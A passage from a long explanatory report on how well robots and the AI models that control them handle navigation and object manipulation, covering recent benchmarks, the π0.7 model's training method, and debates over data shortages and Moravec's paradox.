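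The cat's room also differs from the places where robots have succeeded. Most of the robots that work inside buildings operate in fixed, mapped environments, and Rivière and Denain found that their performance in new buildings is largely untested. They point out that a household customer would not want to retrain a robot after rearranging the furniture. Mapping software can in principle handle a moved sofa, but evidence that it does so reliably is lacking.

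### Language models at the controls

A language model brings something that mapping software lacks. It can understand a request such as "see whether my glasses are on the shelf", and it knows what shelves are for. To find out whether such a model can also control a body, Anthropic's Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models from several companies in July 2026. The bodies included a simulated Go2, a simulated G1 humanoid, a simulated robot arm and some much simpler devices, such as a pendulum to balance. The models could control them in four ways:

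- Direct control: the model chooses each movement command itself, such as the torque on every joint.
- Code: the model writes a program that reads the sensors and commands the motors.
- Training: the model designs a reward and trains a new policy by reinforcement learning.
- Steering: the model gives orders to an existing policy, which takes care of the detailed movements.

The overall scores ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which is more than three times as high. Each score is an average over many bodies, tasks and control methods, scaled so that tasks with different units can be combined. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than as success rates, and 0.389 doesn't mean that the model succeeded 39% of the time.

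How a model controlled the body mattered as much as which model it was. Models did worst when they had to move the joints themselves. No model got the humanoid up from the floor. Several newer models could write a program that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test allowed. But when the robot's starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

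The models were too slow to control these legged robots in real time, which takes about 83 decisions a second. They made 0.2 to 0.4, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. If the cat jumps just high enough to reach a shelf 75 cm above the sofa, the jump takes √(2 × 0.75 ÷ 9.81), or about 0.4 seconds. In that time, a policy running at 50 decisions a second makes about 20, while a language model would not have finished its first.

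But slowness can't explain the failure to stand up, because the researchers paused the simulator while each model was thinking. More written reasoning usually didn't help either, and on some tasks it made newer models worse. In a body with 29 joints, a small mistake in one joint can tip the whole robot over unless the next command corrects it. Controlling such a body seems to require the kind of wordless skill that a walking policy learns from millions of falls.

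The models were better at learning from a few failures. For one test, Berman and colleagues invented a game like pinball so that no model could have seen it in training. The aim was to keep the ball in the air as long as possible by bouncing it gently off two flippers. Newer models were hardly better than older ones on their first attempt, but when writing code, they improved much more than the older ones on later attempts.

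### A compass and a cursor

The arm was easier to control in one respect, because it was fixed in place and couldn't fall over. The models had to carry out kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They received camera images and readings from the gripper, and chose where to move the gripper next. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often, but usually failed before completing the task.

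Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor, a small red X that they could move over the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A coloured depth map of the whole image barely helped, although it contained much the same information. The models seem to have had trouble reading a precise distance from an image, which the cursor gave them.

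The language models had a similar problem when moving a robot. In these tests, a ready-made policy kept the simulated Go2 walking, and the language model only had to tell it how fast to go and where to turn. The eleven tasks resemble what the cat does in the living room. In one, the robot had to pass through gaps of different widths in a series of walls, which tests whether the model can account for the robot's size. In another, it followed markers along a winding path and then had to return to the start after they disappeared. A third put invisible walls between the robot and a goal it could see.

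Mythos Preview again had the best score, 54 out of 100. Models could walk to a visible target and make other simple trips, but they failed when they had to keep track of their position for long or plan a whole route in advance. Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at noticing that a turn had fallen short, but it scored only 3% with the invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

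Here the most useful aid was a compass, a line of text with the robot's heading in degrees. It raised every model's score at every setting tested. Small heading errors matter because they take the robot further off course as it moves. A robot that is 10 degrees off ends up 87 cm to one side after walking 5 metres, which is enough to miss a doorway. A compass is one of the cheapest parts a robot can have, so this weakness should be easy to fix.

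Planning ahead will be harder to fix. In one task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write every movement command before the robot set off, with no camera to correct it. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer and harder course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands rather than how to plan routes in general.

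There is also some evidence that the models don't build a lasting picture of their surroundings. When the researchers deleted all the images and actions from the arm tasks except the beginning and the last few steps, most models did about as well as before, and some did better. An arm above a kitchen counter needs less memory than a robot exploring a house, so this is only indirect evidence about maps. But it is consistent with the trouble models had finding their way back.

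### Once around the office

The researchers also had a real Go2 walk around their office. They made too few runs to calculate success rates, but the failures resembled those in simulation.

In one task, the robot started with its back to an overturned table about 7.6 metres away, marked with a large blue X. Many models found the table but stopped the robot too far short of it. Older models sometimes steered the robot past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot towards the door at speed until someone stopped it.

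No model completed a lap of the office corridors using the camera alone. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others estimated that they were well into the next corridor before they had reached it, and turned again. A robot that turned too far often walked back the way it had come.

The strangest failure involved a green cross that the researchers had drawn in the middle of the camera image as an aid. Opus 4.6 used it sensibly to stay straight in a corridor. But when a small rubbish bin was directly in front of the robot, the model reasoned that the bin was out of the way because it was to the left of the cross. The robot walked into the bin, caught it with a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers intervened. The model had recognised the bin as something to avoid, but had not accounted for the robot's body being wider than the cross.

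### Easier bodies

A model that fails with a legged robot may do better with a wheeled one. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the start-up Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot made its own map, tracked its position, avoided obstacles and planned paths. The model could drive and turn the robot, take photos, send messages, view the map and send the robot to coordinates on it.

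The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its trials. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page averaged 95%, without being told the tasks or the layout beforehand. All the models are now more than a year old, and each tried every task only five times.

The 40% doesn't purely measure spatial cognition either. One task required the model to notice that a person had left the spot marked on the map and to ask where they were. Every model failed it every time. Another required the model to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. By contrast, three of the six models always found the packages by the entrance.

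The most relevant task limited each movement to 4 metres, so the model had to divide a long trip into stages. People always succeeded. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in 60% of trials, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck. Models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when walls blocked the way. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around the corner and got close enough to finish.

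The robot also drove down stairs. It stopped trying to after the researchers told the model that it had wheels, but they point out that nobody can list every such limit for a more complicated robot. This information wasn't always enough, because models often couldn't tell stairs from a ramp. One model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the distance and drove off the edge.

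A more recent test used much newer models and got better results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) set ten household and light industrial tasks for a simulated G1, including the laundry task that all nine models failed. Each model practised every task five times and could keep the notes and programs it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

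GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor belt.

The nine perfect scores for crossing the warehouse add up to 90 successes in 90 episodes. Some of the large apparent improvement over the robots that got lost in Anthropic's corridors is probably real, since the earlier study tested no models from the GPT-6 generation. But the later test also had easier conditions, because the models had practised, could reuse their code, and moved through simulated rooms. And since every score was perfect, the task can't show where the models' limits lie.

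The robot was also slow. According to Laurente-Ticong, it moved for only a small fraction of each session, and whenever it got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

Each of these tests hands part of the cat's work to something other than the language model:

| Test | What other software does | What the model does | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
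| Berman and colleagues, humanoid standing up | Nothing, though the simulator waits | Controls the joints, directly or through its own code or policy | No successes |
| Berman and colleagues, four-legged navigation | Walks and balances | Steers, mostly by camera | 54 out of 100 |
| Sharrock and colleagues, wheeled robot | Maps, avoids obstacles and plans paths | Chooses where to go and deals with people | 40% of trials |
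| Artificial Analysis, humanoid tasks | Balances | Writes code to walk, look and handle objects, after practice | 61% of episodes |

The tasks are too different to compare the scores. Still, none of the studies in the table required a language model to do everything at once in real time, and the humanoid's fall suggests that a model would do badly if one did.

### One robot for the whole trip

Machines can now match several parts of what the cat does, each separately. Mapping software can find the free space on a flat floor, check that the robot fits, update the map and plan a route. Policies trained in simulation can balance, recover from a shove and jump onto a platform twice as high as the robot. The clearest exception is judging whether the shelf will hold. Vision-language models trained on block towers judged photographs of real towers correctly only about 60% of the time, and a wall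 shelf with hidden brackets is probably harder.

Some systems already combine a few of the parts. The humanoid that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen in HomeBody first explored the room, with Astra choosing where it should go. It built a map from laser scans and saved images of what it saw, which is how it later found the drawer with the medicine. Huh and colleagues then had Astra build a simulated copy of the room from these data to help it reason about places out of view. So the system could remember a map, choose its own destinations and walk to them. But its skills didn't include jumping, and its two published tasks didn't require it to cope with furniture that had moved since it explored.

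Figure's Helix 02 combines walking and handling objects, which engineers used to keep separate. A robot's balance shifts when it lifts something, and its reach changes when it takes a step, so older robots walked, stopped, steadied themselves, grasped and walked on. Helix 02 controls the whole body at once, with one layer correcting balance 1,000 times a second and another directing the joints 200 times a second. In a four-minute demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. But The Decoder notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that it is unclear how the robot would handle a different kitchen.

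A robot built from good parts can still fail often, partly because the parts' failures add up. Suppose a robot needs all six of the cat's abilities to cross the room, each works 95% of the time, and the failures are independent. The robot then succeeds in 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of attempts. The success rate can be higher if one part makes up for another's mistakes, as when good balance saves a badly chosen step, or lower if mistakes spread, as when a wrong heading spoils the map.

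The parts also need to share information, which they mostly don't do now. Whether a shelf belongs on the route depends on how high the robot can jump from a soft sofa. A planner for a wheeled robot can ignore this and treat the shelf as an obstacle. Training has adapted the parkour policies to what the legs of one body can do, but they don't search a room for the best way to a shelf. The language models can name the shelf as a destination, but they have sent a wheeled robot down the stairs.

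A cat decides whether to jump and which route to take at the same time. It can look at a shelf, change its mind at the edge of the sofa and go around by the windowsill. To match this, a robot would need to estimate what its own body can do in that room, and revise the estimate within a fraction of a second when a cushion gives way. No robot has yet shown that it can do this reliably in homes it hasn't seen before.

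## Handling objects

Picking up an object mostly takes sensorimotor skill, because the robot's hand has to close in the right place, at the right moment and with the right force. Intuitive physics also helps, since a full jug tips differently from an empty one.

Robot companies used to train a separate model for each task. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a model with broad pretraining. Many of these models are vision-language-action models. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and its pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

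### From noise to movement

Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. The model, described by Ai, Amin and colleagues in *π0.7*, has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them are in its backbone, a vision-language model that had already learned from text and images what a peeler looks like and what people do with it. A smaller action network, with 860 million parameters, uses the backbone's internal activity to produce the movements.

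The model receives images from up to four cameras, some earlier frames from each, and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs 50 small movement steps at a time, which together last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 of these before switching to a newer set.

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Other recordings show robots working on their own, sometimes badly, and people doing chores while wearing head-mounted cameras.

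Training a robot to copy people is hard because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and a cup. Half the operators steer 10 cm to the left of it and half 10 cm to the right. A network that learns to give the single answer with the smallest average squared error will take the path midway between them and hit the vase.

The action network avoids this with a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and learns which way to shift them until they form a sensible movement. In its standard form, the quantity that training reduces is:

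loss = ‖network(mixture, t, scene) − (recorded movement − noise)‖²

The mixture is t × recorded movement + (1 − t) × noise, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixture, t and the scene as input and is trained to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. The bars and the small 2 stand for the squared size of its error.

For example, if the recorded movement is a single number, 10 cm, the noise is 2 and t is 0.25, then the mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The correct output is 10 − 2 = 8. If the network outputs 6, the loss is (8 − 6)² = 4.

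When the robot is working, it has no recorded movement to mix in, so the network starts from pure noise and improves it in five rounds, each time adding a fifth of its own answer. For example, if the noise starts at 2 and the network correctly answers 8 each time, the value goes through 3.6, 5.2, 6.8 and 8.4 and arrives at 10. With the vase in the way, noise that happens to lie slightly to one side tends to become a path around that side.

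The action network's errors never change the backbone during training. The backbone learns separately to predict a coded version of the movements, much as it earlier learned to predict words, because this training is more stable.

### Marks out of five

Earlier models from Physical Intelligence received a short instruction such as "clean the kitchen". The prompt for π0.7 can also include the current step, how long the job takes, a quality mark from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake. During training, these labels describe what happened in each recording, and people assign the quality marks and flag the mistakes. When the robot is in use, the company sets the labels to the result it wants, which always means a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a time near the fast end of the recorded range.

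The labels make bad recordings useful. Without them, a model trained on a mixture of neat and clumsy folding learns to fold somewhere in between. Ai and colleagues tested this by sorting their recordings of laundry folding by speed and quality. They trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the recordings, once with labels and once without. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without could get worse. Each pair of models learned from the same recordings, so the labels must account for the difference.

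For tasks that need a lot of dexterity, the robot also exaggerates the effect of the labels. At each round of noise removal it uses:

answer used = answer with labels + β × (answer with labels − answer without labels)

If asking for high quality changes the network's answer from 10 to 11, and β is 1.7, the robot uses 12.7.

The prompt can also include pictures of the goal. A picture can show where to hold the handle, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify. A separate world model, built from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step, and generates a new one at least every four seconds. π0.7's action network goes straight from the pictures to a movement, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC searches through possible movements.

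Goal pictures matter most when the training recordings would lead the model to do the wrong task. In the training data, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave, never the reverse. A model can learn from this to ignore the instruction and move food to the microwave anyway. With goal pictures, π0.7 could move food from the microwave to the fridge, and Ai and colleagues describe the pictures as critical to its success.

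### A sweet potato and a shirt

The most interesting question about such a model is how well it transfers to objects, places, tasks or robot bodies that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of the model, describes a trial in which the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no recordings. Given only a one-line instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job.

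The robot did much better when a person talked it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company then trained a second model to give these instructions, using the coached sessions as examples, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person. Since words alone made such a difference, without anyone demonstrating the movements, the robot's main problem at first was probably working out the steps rather than carrying them out.

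Physical Intelligence also searched the training data for air fryers. It found two of its own episodes, both from one home, in which a robot closed an air fryer. The other results were some recordings of a different robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. None of them looked much like what the robot did with the sweet potato.

The other main trial tested whether π0.7 could fold laundry with a different robot. The company had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on its pair of UR5e arms, which are large, heavy industrial machines with fairly imprecise grippers. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with the small arms but never with the large ones, succeeded in 80.6%. With partial credit, the operators scored somewhat higher, at 90.9% against π0.7's 85.6%.

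This is a fair test of transfer, because the operators and the model controlled the same unfamiliar machine. It doesn't measure human dexterity well, since the operators were steering awkward arms remotely and would almost never fail to fold a shirt with their own hands.

π0.7 also changed its technique. With the small arms, operators often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. With the large UR5e arms, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better, so it wasn't just replaying the recordings of shirts. But its training data included other jobs on the UR5e arms, such as putting a bag in a backpack, and it could have learned from those how the arms grip best.

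Sceptics can object to all of these results that the model may only be recombining pieces of its training data. Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large for them to establish which tasks are really new, and that the model may succeed mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations. They reply that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation, and that the practical result is the same, since nobody has to record new data for every new job.

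The reply is convincing about usefulness. The owner of a new air fryer doesn't care whether the robot is remixing, and people also learn new appliances by combining things they already know how to do. The reply is less convincing about physical intuition, because a robot can combine movements that worked before without anticipating their effects.

The remixing depends on variety in the training data. When Ai and colleagues retrained the model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest diversity of tasks, it became much worse at short tasks it had never practised, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. Removing a random 20% did far less harm. With all of the data, π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it has practised, but in only 60% to 80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new.

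### The Humanoid Olympic Games

Companies usually choose their own demonstrations, so a list of tasks from someone else is a better test. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed the Humanoid Olympic Games, a set of everyday chores in five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Within months, Physical Intelligence had trained robots to do ten of the 15, and an eleventh with a tool that the rules don't allow. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the attempts:

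| Event | Tasks the robots managed | Tasks their grippers couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | – |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out; fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up |
| Basic tools | Use a key; make a peanut butter sandwich; clean a window | – |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Peel an orange (possible only with a tool) |
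| Wet and slippery | Wash a greasy pan; clean peanut butter off fingers; wipe a counter | – |

The robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average, though they completed 72% of the work if partial progress counts. But the company treated this as a side project, starting from an existing model, π0.6, and collecting less than nine hours of extra data for most tasks.

Its most informative result came from a standard vision-language model that had never been trained on robot data. The company gave this model the same extra training, but it completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress on average. Its earlier training had presumably covered what a sandwich is and which end of a knife to hold, but a few hours of demonstrations weren't enough to turn that knowledge into movement. The result doesn't show what a far larger model could do. Astra later beat the specialised robot models in an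 Nvidia test of simulated object handling, although it had help from other software.

Rivière and Denain report that Holson called turning a key in a lock "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". A person feels the key catch on the edge of the keyhole and slide in. Physical Intelligence's robot had no force sensors, but it had other clues. A camera on the wrist can show that the key has stopped moving, and a joint that stops short of its commanded position suggests that something is in the way. So robots can do some delicate work without a sense of touch, but this one took about five times as long as a person.

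### Eleven jobs for a robot

Rivière and Denain also rated six household and five industrial jobs in February 2026, using the same five levels of readiness as for navigation:

| Job | Level in February 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place mixed goods | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability in warehouses |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour, about four times slower than a worker |
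| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, mostly three to five times slower than people |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% for four rigid connectors in the open, at 27 seconds each; no attempt inside a case |
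| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Dishes, storage and wiping, but no robot does all three |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed one |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Water on the leaves and the floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills such as grilling meat; no pasta or salad |
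| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One kind of plank, with a person doing the screwing |

The jobs near the top let the robot do much the same task over and over. A warehouse can arrange its shelves and bins to suit a machine, and if Amazon's Vulcan robot can't handle an item, it signals for a person to help. DYNA Robotics' laundry robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Household laundry is more varied, since it includes jeans, fitted sheets and unmatched socks as well as rectangular towels.

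Some of these ratings are already out of date. By April, π0.7 could replace the bag in a trash can, peel vegetables and slice a courgette, although the chefs who used an earlier cooking robot still had to prepare the ingredients themselves. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a humanoid's whole body. In one example, a robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on the bottom shelf (Google DeepMind, 2026).

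This model could also tie a trash bag, but only in 44% of attempts, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With the same five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The two movements are nearly mirror images, but screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot must first line up the bulb with the socket's thread. With simple two-fingered grippers, the model succeeded in 74% of general pick-and-place attempts.

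*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model on 10 November. In tests on more than 200 laboratory tasks, the model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task. A task that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time.

The model also did real factory work. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid took loose metal brackets out of crates and put them in trays in the order each car needed, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). It succeeded 96% of the time, and it noticed and filled gaps in the trays by itself. This is impressive for a humanoid on a live production line. But the robot had a few weeks of extra training for the job and did the same job all day. So, like the towel example, this is evidence of reliability at one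 task.

Even there, a 4% failure rate is high for a factory. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said closing this last gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things.

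It is hard to give a single number for how well robots handle objects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts their success rate on household tasks at 12%. The robotics company Figure reported 56% for chores in homes its robots had never seen, and Physical Intelligence reported 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts. These numbers can all be right, because they come from different tasks and different definitions of success.

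### Foresight or practice

A robot that stops a cup from slipping may have used intuitive physics to foresee the slip and tighten its grip in time. Or it may have practised so much that the first sign of slipping triggers the right correction, which is not intuitive physics.

Generalist AI claims to see early signs of "physical commonsense" in its robots, meaning a feel for forces, friction and uncertainty that comes from experience. In one example, a robot catches a slipping washer and nudges it twice to get it into a tight foam slot. In another, a robot pushes a small box of mints away from the side of a bin to make room for its fingers. The company is describing its own product, and it supports the claim with selected moments, not success rates. It also calls the ability reactive and compares it to reflexes and muscle memory, which sounds more like a practiced skill than an ability to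 predict what objects will do.

The robot may have pushed the mints because it was planning the grasp that followed, since the push is pointless otherwise. But people who record training data also push boxes away from walls, so the robot may only have learned from them to push a box that is in a corner. The same doubt applies to the robot that removed the sheet of paper before putting a block in the bowl.

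A vision-language-action model is trained to reproduce recorded movements, not to predict their effects. It might still learn to predict effects because that helps it choose movements, just as video generators turned out to represent more physics than their training directly required. So its training alone doesn't establish whether it has physical intuition. π0.7 has a more explicit kind of foresight in its goal pictures, but these show what the scene should look like if all goes well, not what will happen if the robot squeezes a paper cup too hard.

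Foresight and skill can also come from separate models. Anthropic had general-purpose language models supervise a trained robot policy and decide whether to accept the actions it proposed. Newer models were better at recognising when an action was about to fail. Yet the pair usually did worse than the policy alone, because the supervisors also interfered when they shouldn't have. The strongest supervisors helped only on tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

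Some of the best-known robot demonstrations seem to reflect practice more than physical intuition. Rivière and Denain noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. They also describe a Google DeepMind robot that laced shoes in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but in only 40% of attempts at a messier version after 3,000. If the robot could foresee how a lace would bend, a messy starting position should have mattered less.

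Better tests could separate the two abilities. A robot can pass the most common test, handling new objects, with practised movements and good vision, because a new T-shirt behaves much like an old one. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 has folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, which rules out only the simplest kind of memorisation.

A more revealing test is to change an object's weight or friction without changing its appearance. Someone who picks up an empty milk carton they believed was full will jerk it upwards, which is evidence that they had predicted its weight and prepared their arm for it. A robot that only reacts would grip the full and empty cartons the same way and adjust after the lift began.

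The test works better with a visible clue. Researchers could put two identical bottles on cushions, one full and sinking into its cushion, the other empty. If a robot that had never practised with cushions gripped the full bottle harder from the start, it would have used the same clue as the babies who judge weight by a squashed pillow. To check that the robot wasn't just reacting to the look of a squashed cushion, researchers could press a cushion down with a hidden weight while the robot watched, then see whether it still expected a heavy bottle.

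It is easy to disturb a robot on purpose, and robots already cope with some disturbances. Rivière and Denain mention a controller from the company Skild AI that kept working with jammed motors, missing limbs and unexpected loads, and an earlier Gemini model that carried on when people interfered with its work. These results show that the robots weren't replaying a fixed movement, but they aren't evidence of foresight, because recovering from a shove is a reaction. A test of foresight needs a disturbance that the robot can see coming. If someone rolls a ball towards a cup, a robot with foresight would move the cup or block the ball, while a purely reactive one would only pick the cup up after it fell.

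The success rates for the factory, laundry and Olympic tasks don't come from tests like these, so they are good evidence of skill but don't show whether the robots have foresight. Outside researchers no longer depend on the companies to test for it. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other developers, who can run them on their own robots and could try the test with the bottles and cushions themselves.

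Practice can't fully replace foresight, because some events happen too fast for a robot to react to them. A glass that slides off an 80 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A robot running π0.7 usually moves for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it switches to a newer plan, and working out that plan also takes time. The glass would break before the robot could react to the fall. To save it, the robot would have to start moving while the glass was still on the table.

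## Why machines find this hard

Researchers offer four main explanations for why robots still fail so often at household work. The robots may have too little data, lack something that evolution built into animals, train on the wrong kind of prediction, or have hands and senses that are too crude. It matters which explanation is right because each has a different remedy. A company can buy more data within months and design a better gripper in a year or two, but nobody can predict when researchers will discover a new training method.

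### What a four-year-old has seen

The best-known argument about data is a calculation by LeCun. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, compared what a child sees by the age of four with what a language model reads. He used these inputs:

- A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, or 57.6 million seconds.
- The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 million bytes a second.
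- A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 2 bytes each.

The totals are:

child: 57.6 million × 20 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

language model: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

The child's total is about 58 times as large, which LeCun rounded to 50. At this rate, a child's total exceeds the language model's after about 280 waking hours, in the first month of life.

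The result depends heavily on the figure of 10 bytes a second per fibre. The Next Web reports that in his July 2026 talk in Paris, LeCun put both all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The new total for the child would follow if each fibre carried slightly less than 1 byte a second. The factor of 50 has therefore shrunk to about 1, although LeCun still draws the same conclusion.

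Video is also highly redundant, since each moment looks much like the one before. By the 2024 method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 72 billion bytes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a post in which LeCun replies that this kind of learning needs redundancy. He is right that a model can learn to predict the hidden part of a video only if that part is related to the visible part. But then a learner can learn very different amounts from a byte of video and a byte of text, so comparing their totals tells us little.

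People blind from birth are a harder case for the argument. They receive none of this visual data, yet they know that a dropped cup falls and can find their way around a kitchen. They learn about objects from touch, hearing and movement, which the calculation leaves out. This counts against the idea that the eyes' high data rate is essential, but not against the broader idea that a learner needs contact with the world. LeCun holds the broader view too, saying in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. When Fridman suggested that language, being so compressed, might already contain enough to build a model of the world, LeCun answered that it is too approximate and that people plan physical tasks without using words.

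The strongest objection is that video models have already watched far more than any child. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times the child's 16,000 hours and still did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, so a shortage of things to watch can't be the main problem.

### The missing robot data

Robots face a more specific shortage of data, because a model that learns a movement directly needs recordings that pair what a robot saw with what it did, and the internet contains very few. Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of came to about one year. He concluded that a general-purpose robot was 100,000 years away at this rate,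 but argued that the rate has to change.

Three months later, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and the company was adding more than a year's worth every week. The company had half a million hours by the time of *GEN-1* in April 2026. Much of this kind of data now comes from people using handheld grippers, which are cheaper than robots.

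Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, thinks robots need about 10 million hours of data, roughly 100 times what his company has, according to CNA's *How AI 'world models' are helping robots learn to adapt* (2026). That is about 1,100 years of data, around a ninetieth of Goldberg's figure. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need another 18 years to reach Wang's target and about 1,700 to reach Goldberg's. Neither target is based on measurements of what a robot needs. Goldberg based his on the size of a language model's training set, and nobody has yet trained a robot on 10 million hours of data.

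Goldberg doubted that simulation or online video could fill the gap. Simulation works for walking and flying, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover precise finger movements from a flat picture. He recommended using conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to work now, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots that sort packages. But working robots do the same thing all day, and Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* notes that such repetitive recordings are much less useful for training.

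### A head start from evolution

Moravec explained his paradox by evolution. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, he argued, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition. The brain therefore has excellent machinery for seeing and hardly any for arithmetic, which is why seeing feels effortless and arithmetic feels hard. A computer starts with no machinery for either, so arithmetic is much easier to program than seeing.

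Newborn animals are the best evidence that some physical intuition is innate. A foal can walk within a few hours of birth. Even at the rate LeCun assumed for a child's eyes, two hours of seeing would give it 144 billion bytes, less than 1% of the language model's training text. The newborn chicks that seemed to track hidden objects, contrary to all their experience, are further evidence.

But animals can't inherit a recording of their ancestors' experience, because a genome is too small to hold one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. So animals must inherit mostly a suitable body, some rough wiring and good rules for learning. Engineers may find substitutes for these much faster than evolution found the originals. A developer has already trained a humanoid's walking policy in under a minute.

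The order in which robots have acquired skills doesn't fit Moravec's explanation well either. Robots now outrun people but still struggle to fold laundry. By his account, walking and running should have been harder to engineer, because legs are far older than hands that can use tools.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, and he calls the evolutionary explanation for it highly dubious. He thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which ones will be hard.

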